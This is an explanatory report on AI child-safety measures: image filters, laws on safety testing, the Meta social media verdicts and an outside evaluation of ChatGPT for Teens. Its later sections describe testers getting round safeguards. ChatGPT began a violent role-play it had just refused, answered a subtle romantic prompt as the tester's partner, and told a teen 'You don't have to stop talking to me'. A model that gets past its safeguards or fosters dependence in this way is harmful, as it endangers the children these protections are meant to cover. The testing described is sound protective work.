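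This stage matters most for models that anyone can download, since users can delete the filters that come with them. Offenders can undo even careful training by training a downloaded model further on abuse images, but this takes more skill and effort, and requires material that is already illegal to possess.

If a model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can also place one filter on requests and another on finished images. Suppose 100,000 people ask for abuse images and each filter misses 5% of what it checks. The first filter lets 5,000 requests through, and the second lets through 250 of the resulting images if the two filters' mistakes are unrelated. But the mistakes may be related. A request that never mentions age can get past the first filter, and a picture of a 16-year-old who looks 19 can get past the second.

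Controls on distribution come last. They can limit how far an image spreads, but by then someone has made it and perhaps shown it to the victim's classmates. Websites can use hash matching to block known images, and app stores and search engines can refuse to list "nudification" services, which are designed to make people in photographs appear naked. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

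Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned AI systems built to produce CSAM or sexual images of real people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the ban also covers general tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Grok's editing feature of December 2025 fits that description fairly well. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification websites still accessible as the ban came into force, though that was too early to judge how well it is enforced.

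### What companies promised

In April 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, an American non-profit concerned with responsible technology, published principles that cover all these stages. The ten companies that signed at the start included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Stability AI, but not xAI.

The companies agreed to keep CSAM out of their training data, to separate images of children from adult sexual content, and to release models only after evaluating them for child safety. They also agreed to keep looking for abuse after release and to remove tools made for it. The principles are voluntary, and Thorn cannot fine companies that ignore them.

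The signatories committed to publishing their progress. Their updates tend to describe the measures they have adopted and count the accounts they have banned or the reports they have sent. OpenAI's 75,027 reports, for example, show that the company was looking for abuse, but not how many abusive requests succeeded. To show that, a company would have to publish how often its safeguards fail under a realistic test, which is legally difficult.

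### Testing without committing a crime

Testers normally try to make a system fail. But a tester who gets a model to produce a sexual image of a child has created CSAM, and her good intentions may be no defence. A speaker in a House of Lords debate said that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The Home Office minister David Hanson warned that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix worked (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025).

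In November 2025, the British government proposed allowing ministers to authorise organisations, such as AI developers and child-protection charities, to test AI systems. These organisations would have a defence if they committed certain image offences during testing. Hanson's amendments extended the plan to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and systems that give advice on grooming children. Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* reports that the IWF's chief executive said the announcement could be a "vital step" towards making products safe before release.

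That headline appeared before Parliament had passed the bill. It became the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April 2026, and only some of the Act came into force on 29 June, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out. The government's factsheet describes the testing defence as a power that a minister may use. A tester is protected only once the minister has made regulations and approved that tester, so the Act does not itself authorise any company to test.

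The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply an AI model adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The version of the Act current in August listed this offence as not yet in force. The offence has defences for Ofcom and the intelligence services, but a private laboratory would need to use the testing scheme to study such a model.

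American federal law has traditionally had no general exemption for safety testers. The EU's new ban allows defences that exist in national law, so a tester may be protected in one member state but not in another.

Developers without permission to test for this material directly can still test separately whether a model will make sexual images of adults and whether it will make realistic pictures of clothed children. If it does both, they should assume that it can combine them. They can also disconnect the image generator, send forbidden requests to the filter, and count how many it fails to stop.

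A third method is to test whether software recognises children in harmless pictures. OpenAI did this for its video generator Sora in 2024, using almost 5,000 images of real and fictional adults and children. The test measured how often the age filter errs on ordinary pictures. The filter may err more often on sexual images, because offenders have a reason to make the person's age ambiguous, but only an authorised tester could lawfully test this.

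## Could the harms have been foreseen? The comparison with social media

An employee of X could have discovered within minutes that Grok would undress people in photographs. The injuries that families describe in their lawsuits over chatbots developed over months of conversation, so it is harder to say what the developers should have expected. A harm is *foreseeable* if a competent assessor, with the information available before release, would have listed it as a danger. For example, she would need to recognize that lonely users may come to depend on a chatbot, but not predict which children would be hurt or how many.

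Anyone who applies this test today already knows about the deaths, which makes them seem more predictable than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did. Counting only what had been published before each launch helps guard against this bias, but the test can still be too easy to pass, because someone has warned of almost everything. A warning deserves more weight if it was based on observation and the company could easily have found it.

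### Warnings in print before the launches

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the basic danger long before the current products existed. His program ELIZA, published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. In 1976 he wrote that brief contact with such a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

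Evidence about commercial companions followed in January 2022, when the marketing researchers Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina published interviews with 14 users of the chatbot Replika. They concluded that distressed people who lacked human company could become attached to a chatbot, which might help them but might also be addictive and damage their real relationships. Fourteen interviews can't show how common attachment is, but an assessor only needed to know that it happened.

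Developers were giving similar warnings. In December 2021 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a list of 21 risks from language models, including that people would trust and confide in human-like systems too readily. A month later a team at Google published a paper on LaMDA, an experimental chatbot, and warned that people might attribute a personality to such systems, which could make users easier to manipulate. Two members of that team, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022. Both were named on the LaMDA paper, so they almost certainly knew about the risk.

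More specific warnings appeared in early 2023. In early February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Two weeks later, Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five questions per conversation after finding that its responses could go wrong in conversations of 15 or more questions. Both warnings were public when Snap released My AI to subscribers on 27 February.

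Snap had even more evidence of the risks when it opened My AI to all British users on 19 April. In March, a Washington Post columnist had reported that My AI told a supposed 15-year-old how to hide the smell of alcohol at a party. The same month, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a companion chatbot. Even without these reports, Snap cannot easily claim ignorance, because the first version of its own assessment rated harm to teenagers as "probable".

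Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, researchers at Anthropic had shown that chatbots from several companies tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. In its system card for GPT-4o, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI noted that some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and said the subject needed further study. OpenAI published the card in August, after the launch but before most people could use the model's new voice feature.

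So a competent assessor would have listed emotional dependence as a risk before any of these launches, and failures in long conversations before the last two. But she could not have said how often either would happen or how much harm it would do. DeepMind's list had 21 entries, and a company might reasonably have worried more about false information or racist replies. This uncertainty was a good reason to test for dependence or release to adults first, rather than leave dependence out of the assessment.

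### What Meta's own researchers found

Another reason critics of AI companies think the harm was foreseeable is that the industry had just watched something similar happen with social media. Instagram opened in 2010, and hundreds of millions of people had joined by the time the US Surgeon General issued an advisory on social media and young people's mental health in 2023. Instagram introduced special accounts for teenagers in September 2024.

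Meta, which bought Instagram in 2012, knew a good deal about the risks before the public did. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a judge at New Mexico's First Judicial District Court described internal documents that came out at trial. A 2018 report called features such as autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like". Researchers warned in a 2020 presentation that teenagers' pursuit of novelty and reward made them "very vulnerable". According to a 2022 presentation, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

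Some of this research had leaked earlier. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls, and its articles prompted the states' investigation. People often misquote the most famous finding as showing that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and it came from asking them what they thought the cause was.

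Other findings became public only through lawsuits. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing a court filing, that people who gave up Facebook for a week in a 2020 study for Meta felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and said the method was flawed. That may be true, but outside researchers had no chance to judge it.

These documents show what Meta learned from products already in use, not what anyone could have foreseen in 2010. They are better evidence of what Meta could have foreseen about its later products. In August 2020, two years after the internal report on autoplay and endless scrolling, Meta introduced Reels, an endless feed of short videos that play automatically. A company's research on one product can make the dangers of its next one foreseeable, but only to that company if the research stays secret.

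### The 2026 verdicts and the Meta settlement

Four outcomes in 2026 put large sums on these failings.

| Date | Case | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico against Meta, jury | 75,000 breaches of consumer protection law | $375 million |
| 25 March | One user against Meta and Google, Los Angeles jury | Both companies negligent | $6 million |
| 6 August | New Mexico against Meta, judge | Facebook and Instagram a public nuisance | $567 million |
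| 26 August | States against Meta | Settlement without admission of liability | About $12.2 billion to $17.2 billion over ten years |

The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case had used social media compulsively since early childhood and suffered from depression and anxiety, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of each and Google the rest.

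One question on the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026) was whether YouTube, which Google owns, knew or should have known that its design or operation endangered minors, or probably would, if they used it in a "reasonably foreseeable manner". The jurors answered yes. They voted ten to two on foreseeability, negligent design and harm, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*, and California requires nine votes out of twelve.

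New Mexico had accused Meta of misleading the public about safety. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treating young people. He also ordered limits on notifications and a cap of 90 hours' use a month for under-18s. But he refused to order changes to endless scrolling, autoplay or recommendation algorithms, partly because such changes would affect how content appears and so raise free-speech problems. He also thought legislators and executive agencies should make the rules for features used across the industry. Meta said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026).

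PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reports that Meta spent much of its time in court explaining how teenagers get round its safety tools. Meta then, in the judge's words, "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. A company that knows teenagers evade its safeguards should expect them to do the same with its next product. The judge ordered Meta to keep under-18s in New Mexico out of romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots.

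The largest case ended in the second week of its trial, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Public accounts of the sum differ. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments listed in the agreement and gets a minimum of $12.2 billion and a maximum of $17.2 billion. The maximum is close to the $17.1 billion that New Jersey announced. About $459 million of the settlement resolves separate complaints about the sharing of Facebook users' data. Meta's figure of $18 billion apparently includes a large award to Texas.

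Meta owes the last $5 billion or so only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube come under equivalent rules and the richest of them also pay comparable sums. The main terms for users under 18 are:

- a limit of two hours a day across Meta's apps, not counting messages or videos of 22 minutes or more;
- no access to the main features between midnight and 6 a.m.;
- no notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. or during school hours, with exceptions such as security alerts;
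- hidden counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- the option of a chronological feed that is not personalised.

A parent can relax the limits on daily and night-time use. Meta must also sort users by age and meet targets for accuracy. For example, if it uses a commercial method of checking age, it must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, but most of the auditor's recommendations will not be binding.

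Nearly all of these are retrofits. The terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include a promise to review and improve existing protections, but no duty to assess a new feature before launching it, and they do not mention chatbots. The agreement itself excludes products whose main function is an AI chatbot from its definition of the new competitors that would have to accept the same rules. A teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram can still open a companion app from another company.

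### What a verdict or a settlement can prove

The Los Angeles jurors decided only that the two companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman. They did not decide when YouTube should have known of the danger, so their verdict doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen it when the site opened in 2005.

The 75,000 violations in New Mexico's case against Meta represent the number of young people the jury thought the company had misled, some of whom may have come to no harm. The judge had told the jury to count the under-18s who used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used it if informed.

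The judge did find that Meta's platforms are "a significant contributing cause" of a statewide mental health crisis among teenagers. He acknowledged other causes, including abuse, violence, poor neighbourhoods and other social media companies. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital Superfund site* explains that these did not excuse Meta, because under the law a defendant must take its victims as it finds them. That is a sound rule for deciding who pays, but it leaves open the scientific question of how much each cause contributed.

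A settlement proves less, because Meta denied the allegations and the agreement does not set a legal standard of care. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the risk of a huge award. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely. Even if Meta pays the maximum under the settlement, the average annual payment will be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. The settlement is better evidence of what Meta can do. Meta agreed to build time limits and night-time blocks within months, so it would struggle to argue that they had been impracticable before.

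### How much social media harms teenagers

Scientists still disagree on the question the courts in Los Angeles and New Mexico had to decide. In 2023 a committee of the American National Academies reviewed the research and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population. The committee thought social media could harm some young people and help others. Meta used the report as evidence in New Mexico.

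Most studies find that teenagers who use social media more have slightly worse mental health. In 2024 Luisa Fassi and colleagues published a review of 143 studies covering more than a million adolescents. Among adolescents with mental health conditions, the correlation between time on social media and symptoms such as anxiety and depression was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The results for other adolescents were similar. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that use of digital technology, including social media, explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being.

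A figure that small can still matter. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, half of whom use social media heavily. Depression affects 100 of the 500 heavy users and 75 of the 500 light users. Heavy use then explains only about 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed, because most depressed teenagers would be depressed anyway and most heavy users are well. But if heavy use caused the difference, it would be responsible for 25 cases, a quarter of those among heavy users. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and others also argue that the link is stronger among girls than the average for all teenagers.

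The dispute is therefore mainly about cause. Unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online, just as loneliness may lead them to chatbots. Experiments can help, but the results are mixed. In a 2020 study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, which improved their well-being by a small 0.09 standard deviations. In 2024 Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect of about the same size, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that many of the experiments lasted only days, and that people may feel worse in the first days after giving up a habit. Most of the participants were adults, and none of these experiments shows what would happen if a whole school gave up Instagram together.

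The New Mexico judge relied on a much larger estimate. Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, calculated that 1 in 10 New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. That was 21% of all the children with a concern, which implies that almost half of the state's children had one. The category must therefore be broad, and PPC Land lists lost sleep among its components. Ward used a 2023 survey, adjusted for other influences, and drew on studies with stronger designs. But, as in the Danish survey of chatbot users, the distress may have come before the use, and the adjustment could not account for influences that the survey did not measure. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but the judge found that expert's own presentation of the data incomplete.

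Researchers still dispute social media's average effect on mood in 2026, so Instagram's founders could not have known it in 2010. But they could have foreseen that adults would use a photo-sharing app to approach children, because men had been approaching them in chat rooms since the 1990s. For both social media and chatbots, the familiar danger was much easier to predict than the slow effect on mood.

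### Where chatbots differ from social media

Social media and AI companies both have very young users and reasons to keep them coming back. OpenAI rejects the second point. It said in August 2025 that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that it cared more about being helpful than about how long they spent using ChatGPT. But two months later it had a target for increasing daily users, and in early 2026 it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, though not for users it believes to be under 18. A business that sells advertisements earns more when people stay longer, even if its staff don't intend to keep them there.

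A better objection to the comparison is that chatbots are useful. ITIF, the Washington think tank that opposes time limits for minors, also rejects the analogy. A two-hour limit on Instagram mostly deprives a teenager of some entertainment, while the same limit on a homework chatbot might stop her halfway through an essay. A time limit would also do little about the worst failures, since a chatbot can give a suicidal teenager dangerous advice in five minutes. Limits make more sense for companion chatbots, where dependence probably develops over hours of conversation.

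A chatbot conversation is also private. This removes two of the main dangers of Instagram, because the boy with the homework chatbot is not comparing his likes with his classmates' and no stranger can message him through it. But a friend who sees an alarming post on Instagram can call him or tell a teacher, while nobody sees what he types to the chatbot unless the company has arranged for an adult to be told.

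AI companies also have more control over the words their users read than social media companies do. Social media companies mostly choose which of other people's posts to show, and much of the argument in court was about separating the companies' design from their users' speech. A chatbot's developer trains the model that writes every reply, so it can make whole kinds of reply rarer before anyone uses the product. Instagram could not do this with its users' posts. The parties in the suits against AI companies still dispute how the law should treat chatbot replies.

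Because of these differences, studies of Instagram cannot show how much harm chatbots do. The average effect could be smaller, because chatbot conversations have no public audience, or larger, because a program that answers personally may influence a teenager more than a feed does. The comparison is more useful as a warning about relying on companies to study their products in private and act on what they find.

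The comparison also suggests that AI companies will have less time than social media companies had. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King, a researcher at Stanford, as saying the settlement put AI developers on notice that they would not have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy". Instagram had been available for 13 years when the states sued Meta in October 2023, whereas Character.AI had been available for only two when Megan Garcia sued over her son's death.

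## Safeguards designed for young users, and how well they work

Most safeguards for teenagers are additions to chatbots that companies first built for adults. The best-studied example is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT. It includes nearly every kind of safeguard that companies use for young people. An outside group tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in the weeks before the launch.

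### What OpenAI launched

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, instructions, filters and screens on top of the existing product. It is not a separate app or a separate model. OpenAI switches it on for users who give their age as 13 to 17 and for users whom its software judges to be under 18. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company promised that the new mode would:

- handle subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex more cautiously by default;
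- avoid romantic language, and avoid encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings;
- remind teenagers to take breaks and that they are talking to an AI;
- alert parents who had linked their account to their child's about some conversations on eating disorders, as it already did for suicide and self-harm;
- steer pupils who wanted a quick answer towards working through the problem.

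Some of this was older. OpenAI had introduced parental controls in September 2025 and age prediction in January 2026.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT before the launch, from 13 July to 17 August, and ran the same tests again afterwards, from 25 August to 28 September. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period, mostly from accounts with a stated age of 13 to 17. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute rates the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and calls on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. Common Sense Media, which takes money from OpenAI, had already given ChatGPT poor ratings in 2025. Some safeguards did well, so the individual results are more informative than the rating.

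### Working out who is a teenager

The new teen mode does not protect a 13-year-old whom ChatGPT classifies as an adult. The simplest form of age assurance is to ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up. Checking a passport is much more reliable, but it requires adults to hand over identity documents. Software can also estimate a person's age from a photograph or infer it from behaviour, such as how they use a device. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* covers inference separately. OpenAI infers age from the topics a person discusses, the times of day they are active, how long they have had the account and the age they gave. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adults whom the software places in teen mode can leave it by verifying their age.

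Any such software will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them under 18, and the software misclassifies 12 of the minors and 45 of the 900 adults. Teen mode then holds 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people in it are adults, even though the software classifies 95% of adults correctly. The company could set the software to classify users as minors on weaker evidence. That might reduce the number of minors it misses to 3 but raise the number of adults in teen mode to 180, almost twice the number of minors there.

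An adult mistakenly placed in teen mode loses access to some content but can get it back by proving his age. Placing a 13-year-old in adult mode is a more serious error, because she loses every protection designed for her and is unlikely to complain. A company that cares mainly about safety should therefore accept misclassifying many adults to avoid misclassifying a few teenagers.

The 12% in this example comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, so an error of that size would leave about 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since. Meta's settlement sets a limit of 3% for commercial age checks, but it leaves out 16- and 17-year-olds, who are harder to tell from adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new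 age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from adults who were classed as minors, but complaints don't show how common that error is.

There are better figures for software that estimates age from faces. The table gives average error rates from an Australian government trial, as reported in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025).

| True age | Errors when users must be 13 or over | Errors when users must be 16 or over |
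|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% let in | 25% let in (everyone under 13) |
| 13 | 24% kept out | 38% let in |
| 14 | 10% kept out | 59% let in |
| 15 | 6% kept out | 73% let in |
| 16 | 1% kept out | 14% kept out |
| 17 | 1% kept out | 9% kept out |

These results are poor, and those in the right-hand column would be worse if the organisers had not excluded two providers that did consistently badly. The Age Check Certification Scheme says that people who expect such software to enforce an exact age misunderstand it, and recommends a buffer. For example, a service for adults could admit people who look 21 or older, refuse those who look under 15 and ask everyone in between for further proof.

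A wide buffer works much better. The American standards agency NIST measures how often software mistakes a minor for someone aged 25 or older. The lowest rate in May 2026 was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But with that buffer, most people aged 18 to 24 would have to prove their age another way. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy also depends heavily on a person's sex and region of birth and on the quality of the picture. Some people would therefore be more likely than others to face the extra checks.

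The Youth AI Safety Institute tested OpenAI's age prediction with several accounts that gave the user's age as 19. Its testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, about subjects such as starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to teen mode.

OpenAI replied that it deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). In the meantime, it gives users some extra protection, though less than in teen mode. A seven-day test therefore can't rule out that the system would have identified the child as a minor later, but it does show that a child can spend a week in the adult version after stating her age. Fowler (2026) considers that far too long in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested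 it with 4,000 prompts*.

OpenAI had also told Fortune in October 2025 that ChatGPT would default to the under-18 version whenever it could not confidently confirm a user's age. OpenAI has a reason not to act on one sentence, since an adult might type "I am 13" while writing a story. But it could switch the account at once and let the adult verify their age, which would inconvenience the adult, who is better able to deal with it than a child.

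### Written rules and filters

Part of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave, covers users under 18. Among other things, the model should not take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play with them, even if the scene is not explicit.

Training and instructions can't guarantee that the model follows these rules, so filters serve as a backup. A typical filter, or classifier, scores each message for, say, sexual content, and the company chooses the score at which the filter blocks the message or triggers a more cautious reply. A lower threshold catches more hints of sexual content but also blocks more harmless messages.

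ChatGPT did best with the most explicit requests. It refused openly romantic or sexual role-play every time, and it generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. In 2025, by contrast, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate got a suicide plan out of GPT-4o in about an hour. The two groups used different questions, so comparing their results doesn't show how much ChatGPT improved. ChatGPT for Teens also doesn't explain the refusals of sexual role-play, because ChatGPT was already refusing it in July.

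ChatGPT turned away a tester who wrote that she wanted to kiss it, but less explicit requests got through. When a tester asked whether it was cheating on her, it answered as her partner. The words in that question are harmless by themselves, so a filter needs the context to recognise that the conversation is romantic.

In another test, ChatGPT said it would not act out a scene with a woman threatening herself with a gun, then began the scene in its next sentence. It also agreed to role-play a shooting at a carnival as long as the violence was not graphic, although OpenAI's rule for under-18s has no such exception.

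### Limits on talking like a friend

To test whether the new mode made ChatGPT less like a friend, the Youth AI Safety Institute sent it 168 prompts about everyday teenage life from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies were much the same as before the launch, and a few were nearly identical. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour, deep blue. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to it too much, it took the concern seriously but repeated a sentence it had written in the summer: "You don't have to stop talking to me."

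The Institute applies a strict standard, objecting even to "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me" and arguing that they imply feelings. A distressed teenager might find a reply without such phrases cold, and there is little evidence that the phrases alone do harm. The reply about her friends is more worrying because it weakens good advice from people who know her.

ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described a threatening brother or a stranger online, but it rarely did so when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI could presumably train it to give the same advice in both cases.

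The new mode also lets teenagers choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, pointed out on launch day that this choice may conflict with the rule against encouraging dependence. The Institute did not test these settings, so their effect is unknown.

### Crisis referral before and after the launch

When a user is in crisis, a chatbot is supposed to direct them to help, such as a hotline, a doctor or a parent. It can fail by missing the danger, or by referring people so often that they stop reading the advice.

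The Institute wrote 390 prompts about mental health. Before the tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, so nobody could adjust the standard after seeing the replies. Testers then sent the prompts, both before and after the launch, from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. The table shows the results for those 201 prompts. The last column gives margins of error calculated from the Institute's percentages.

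| What the reply did | Before | After | Change in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% | −10 (± 9) |
| Named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% | −10 (± 9) |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% | −9 (± 10) |
| Gave at least one of these | 77% | 74% | −3 (± 8) |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% | −10 (± 7) |
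| Urged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% | +7 (± 6) |

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different days, so the results would likely have changed somewhat even if OpenAI had altered nothing. For two samples of 201 replies, the standard error of the change in hotline referrals is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 201 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 201), or about 4.5 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of almost 9 points. The true change could plausibly be a fall of anywhere from 1 to 19 points, so chance alone probably does not explain the drop in referrals.

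For replies that gave any resource, the same calculation yields a range from an 11-point fall to a 5-point rise. The 3-point fall is about six replies out of 201 and could easily be chance. The rise in advice to tell an adult is probably real.

The margins are approximate because they were calculated as if the two sets of replies were independent. Testers used the same prompts for both sets, which probably makes the true margins smaller, but some prompts came from the same conversation, which may make them larger. A better test would count how many prompts had a hotline only in the second reply and how many had one only in the first, but the Institute gives only the totals.

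The Institute's summary emphasises that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch. It had already missed 23% before the launch, so this looks more like a long-standing weakness that the new mode failed to correct. ChatGPT fell short of the Institute's 95% standard in both periods.

The changes varied widely by subject. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of replies about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards. For psychosis the share fell from 64% to 32%, and for suicide and self-harm from 88% to 77%. For drugs and alcohol it rose from 4% to 58%. The size of the changes for depression and drugs suggests that something about the system had changed. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists thought none of those prompts called for them.

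A pupil who has felt low for weeks may gain more from telling her mother than from calling a hotline, and ChatGPT recommended that kind of step more often after the launch. But a teenager who is in immediate danger or afraid of her parents needs another source of help.

ChatGPT's replies also became about half as long but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one. Before the launch, nearly all its replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, often one that checked on the teenager's safety, such as whether she felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% contained a question. The clinicians still judged much of the advice sound, and some of it better than in July.

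The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the new mode may not have caused any of these differences. The Institute also did not calculate how closely its raters agreed, which makes the judgements about quality less certain. This matters little for the hotline figures, since anyone can see whether a reply names a hotline.

OpenAI disputes the result. It told Fried that its own, larger-scale data showed ChatGPT displaying more hotline resources to under-18s during the period. Both findings could be true if more teenagers used ChatGPT once school resumed, or if it showed more hotlines in conversations about drugs and fewer in those about depression. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the share of conversations on each subject in which ChatGPT displayed a hotline.

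### Parental alerts

A parent can link their account to a teenager's and receive an email, text or notification when OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk situation. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) points out that the parent can't read the conversations. Families who haven't linked their accounts don't get these alerts, and a teenager can undo the link at any time. Torney and Radesky warn that most families don't benefit from parental controls because parents don't understand them or never set them up.

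Even for linked accounts, good alerts are hard to design because real crises are rare. Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 150 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the rate OpenAI has estimated for users of all ages. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would send 135 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Parents who receive false alarms may start to ignore them. A correct alert can also put a child at risk if the parent is violent, as in one of the Institute's test stories. OpenAI therefore has some reason to wait for more evidence before contacting anyone, but waiting can be disastrous in a real emergency.

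The Institute opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and had testers pose as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

OpenAI objected that most of this testing may have taken place before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The Institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer. The Institute stood by its conclusion but did not say how many accounts were in each group. If only two or three had been linked for long enough, the test would be weak evidence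 that alerts fail once they should be working.

The Institute's other tests produced four alerts, all on accounts that had sent hundreds of prompts over several weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of the relevant tests. These results don't prove the Institute's conclusion that alerts depend on a long history of troubling conversations, because the older accounts had also been linked for much longer and appear to have been paid, while the new ones were free. Testers could separate these explanations by linking a new account, waiting a day and then sending the same messages.

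OpenAI's explanation still describes a serious gap. A parent who links the accounts because she is worried tonight will get no warning for the first three hours, and OpenAI mentioned this delay on its help page only after the Institute's tests. The gap should not have been a surprise. TechRepublic reports that the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, had found delays in OpenAI's earlier parental controls in November 2025.

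The alerts that did arrive did not include the time of the conversation that prompted them, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old. Some mental health apps designed for teenagers do better. When the Institute tested them, a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

### Breaks, quiet hours and homework

The time controls also failed. Testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch and saw two break reminders, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions in which they sent almost 400 prompts across several chats. ChatGPT apparently measured the length of each chat instead of the time a teenager had spent on the app, so a teenager who started new chats often enough would never see a reminder.

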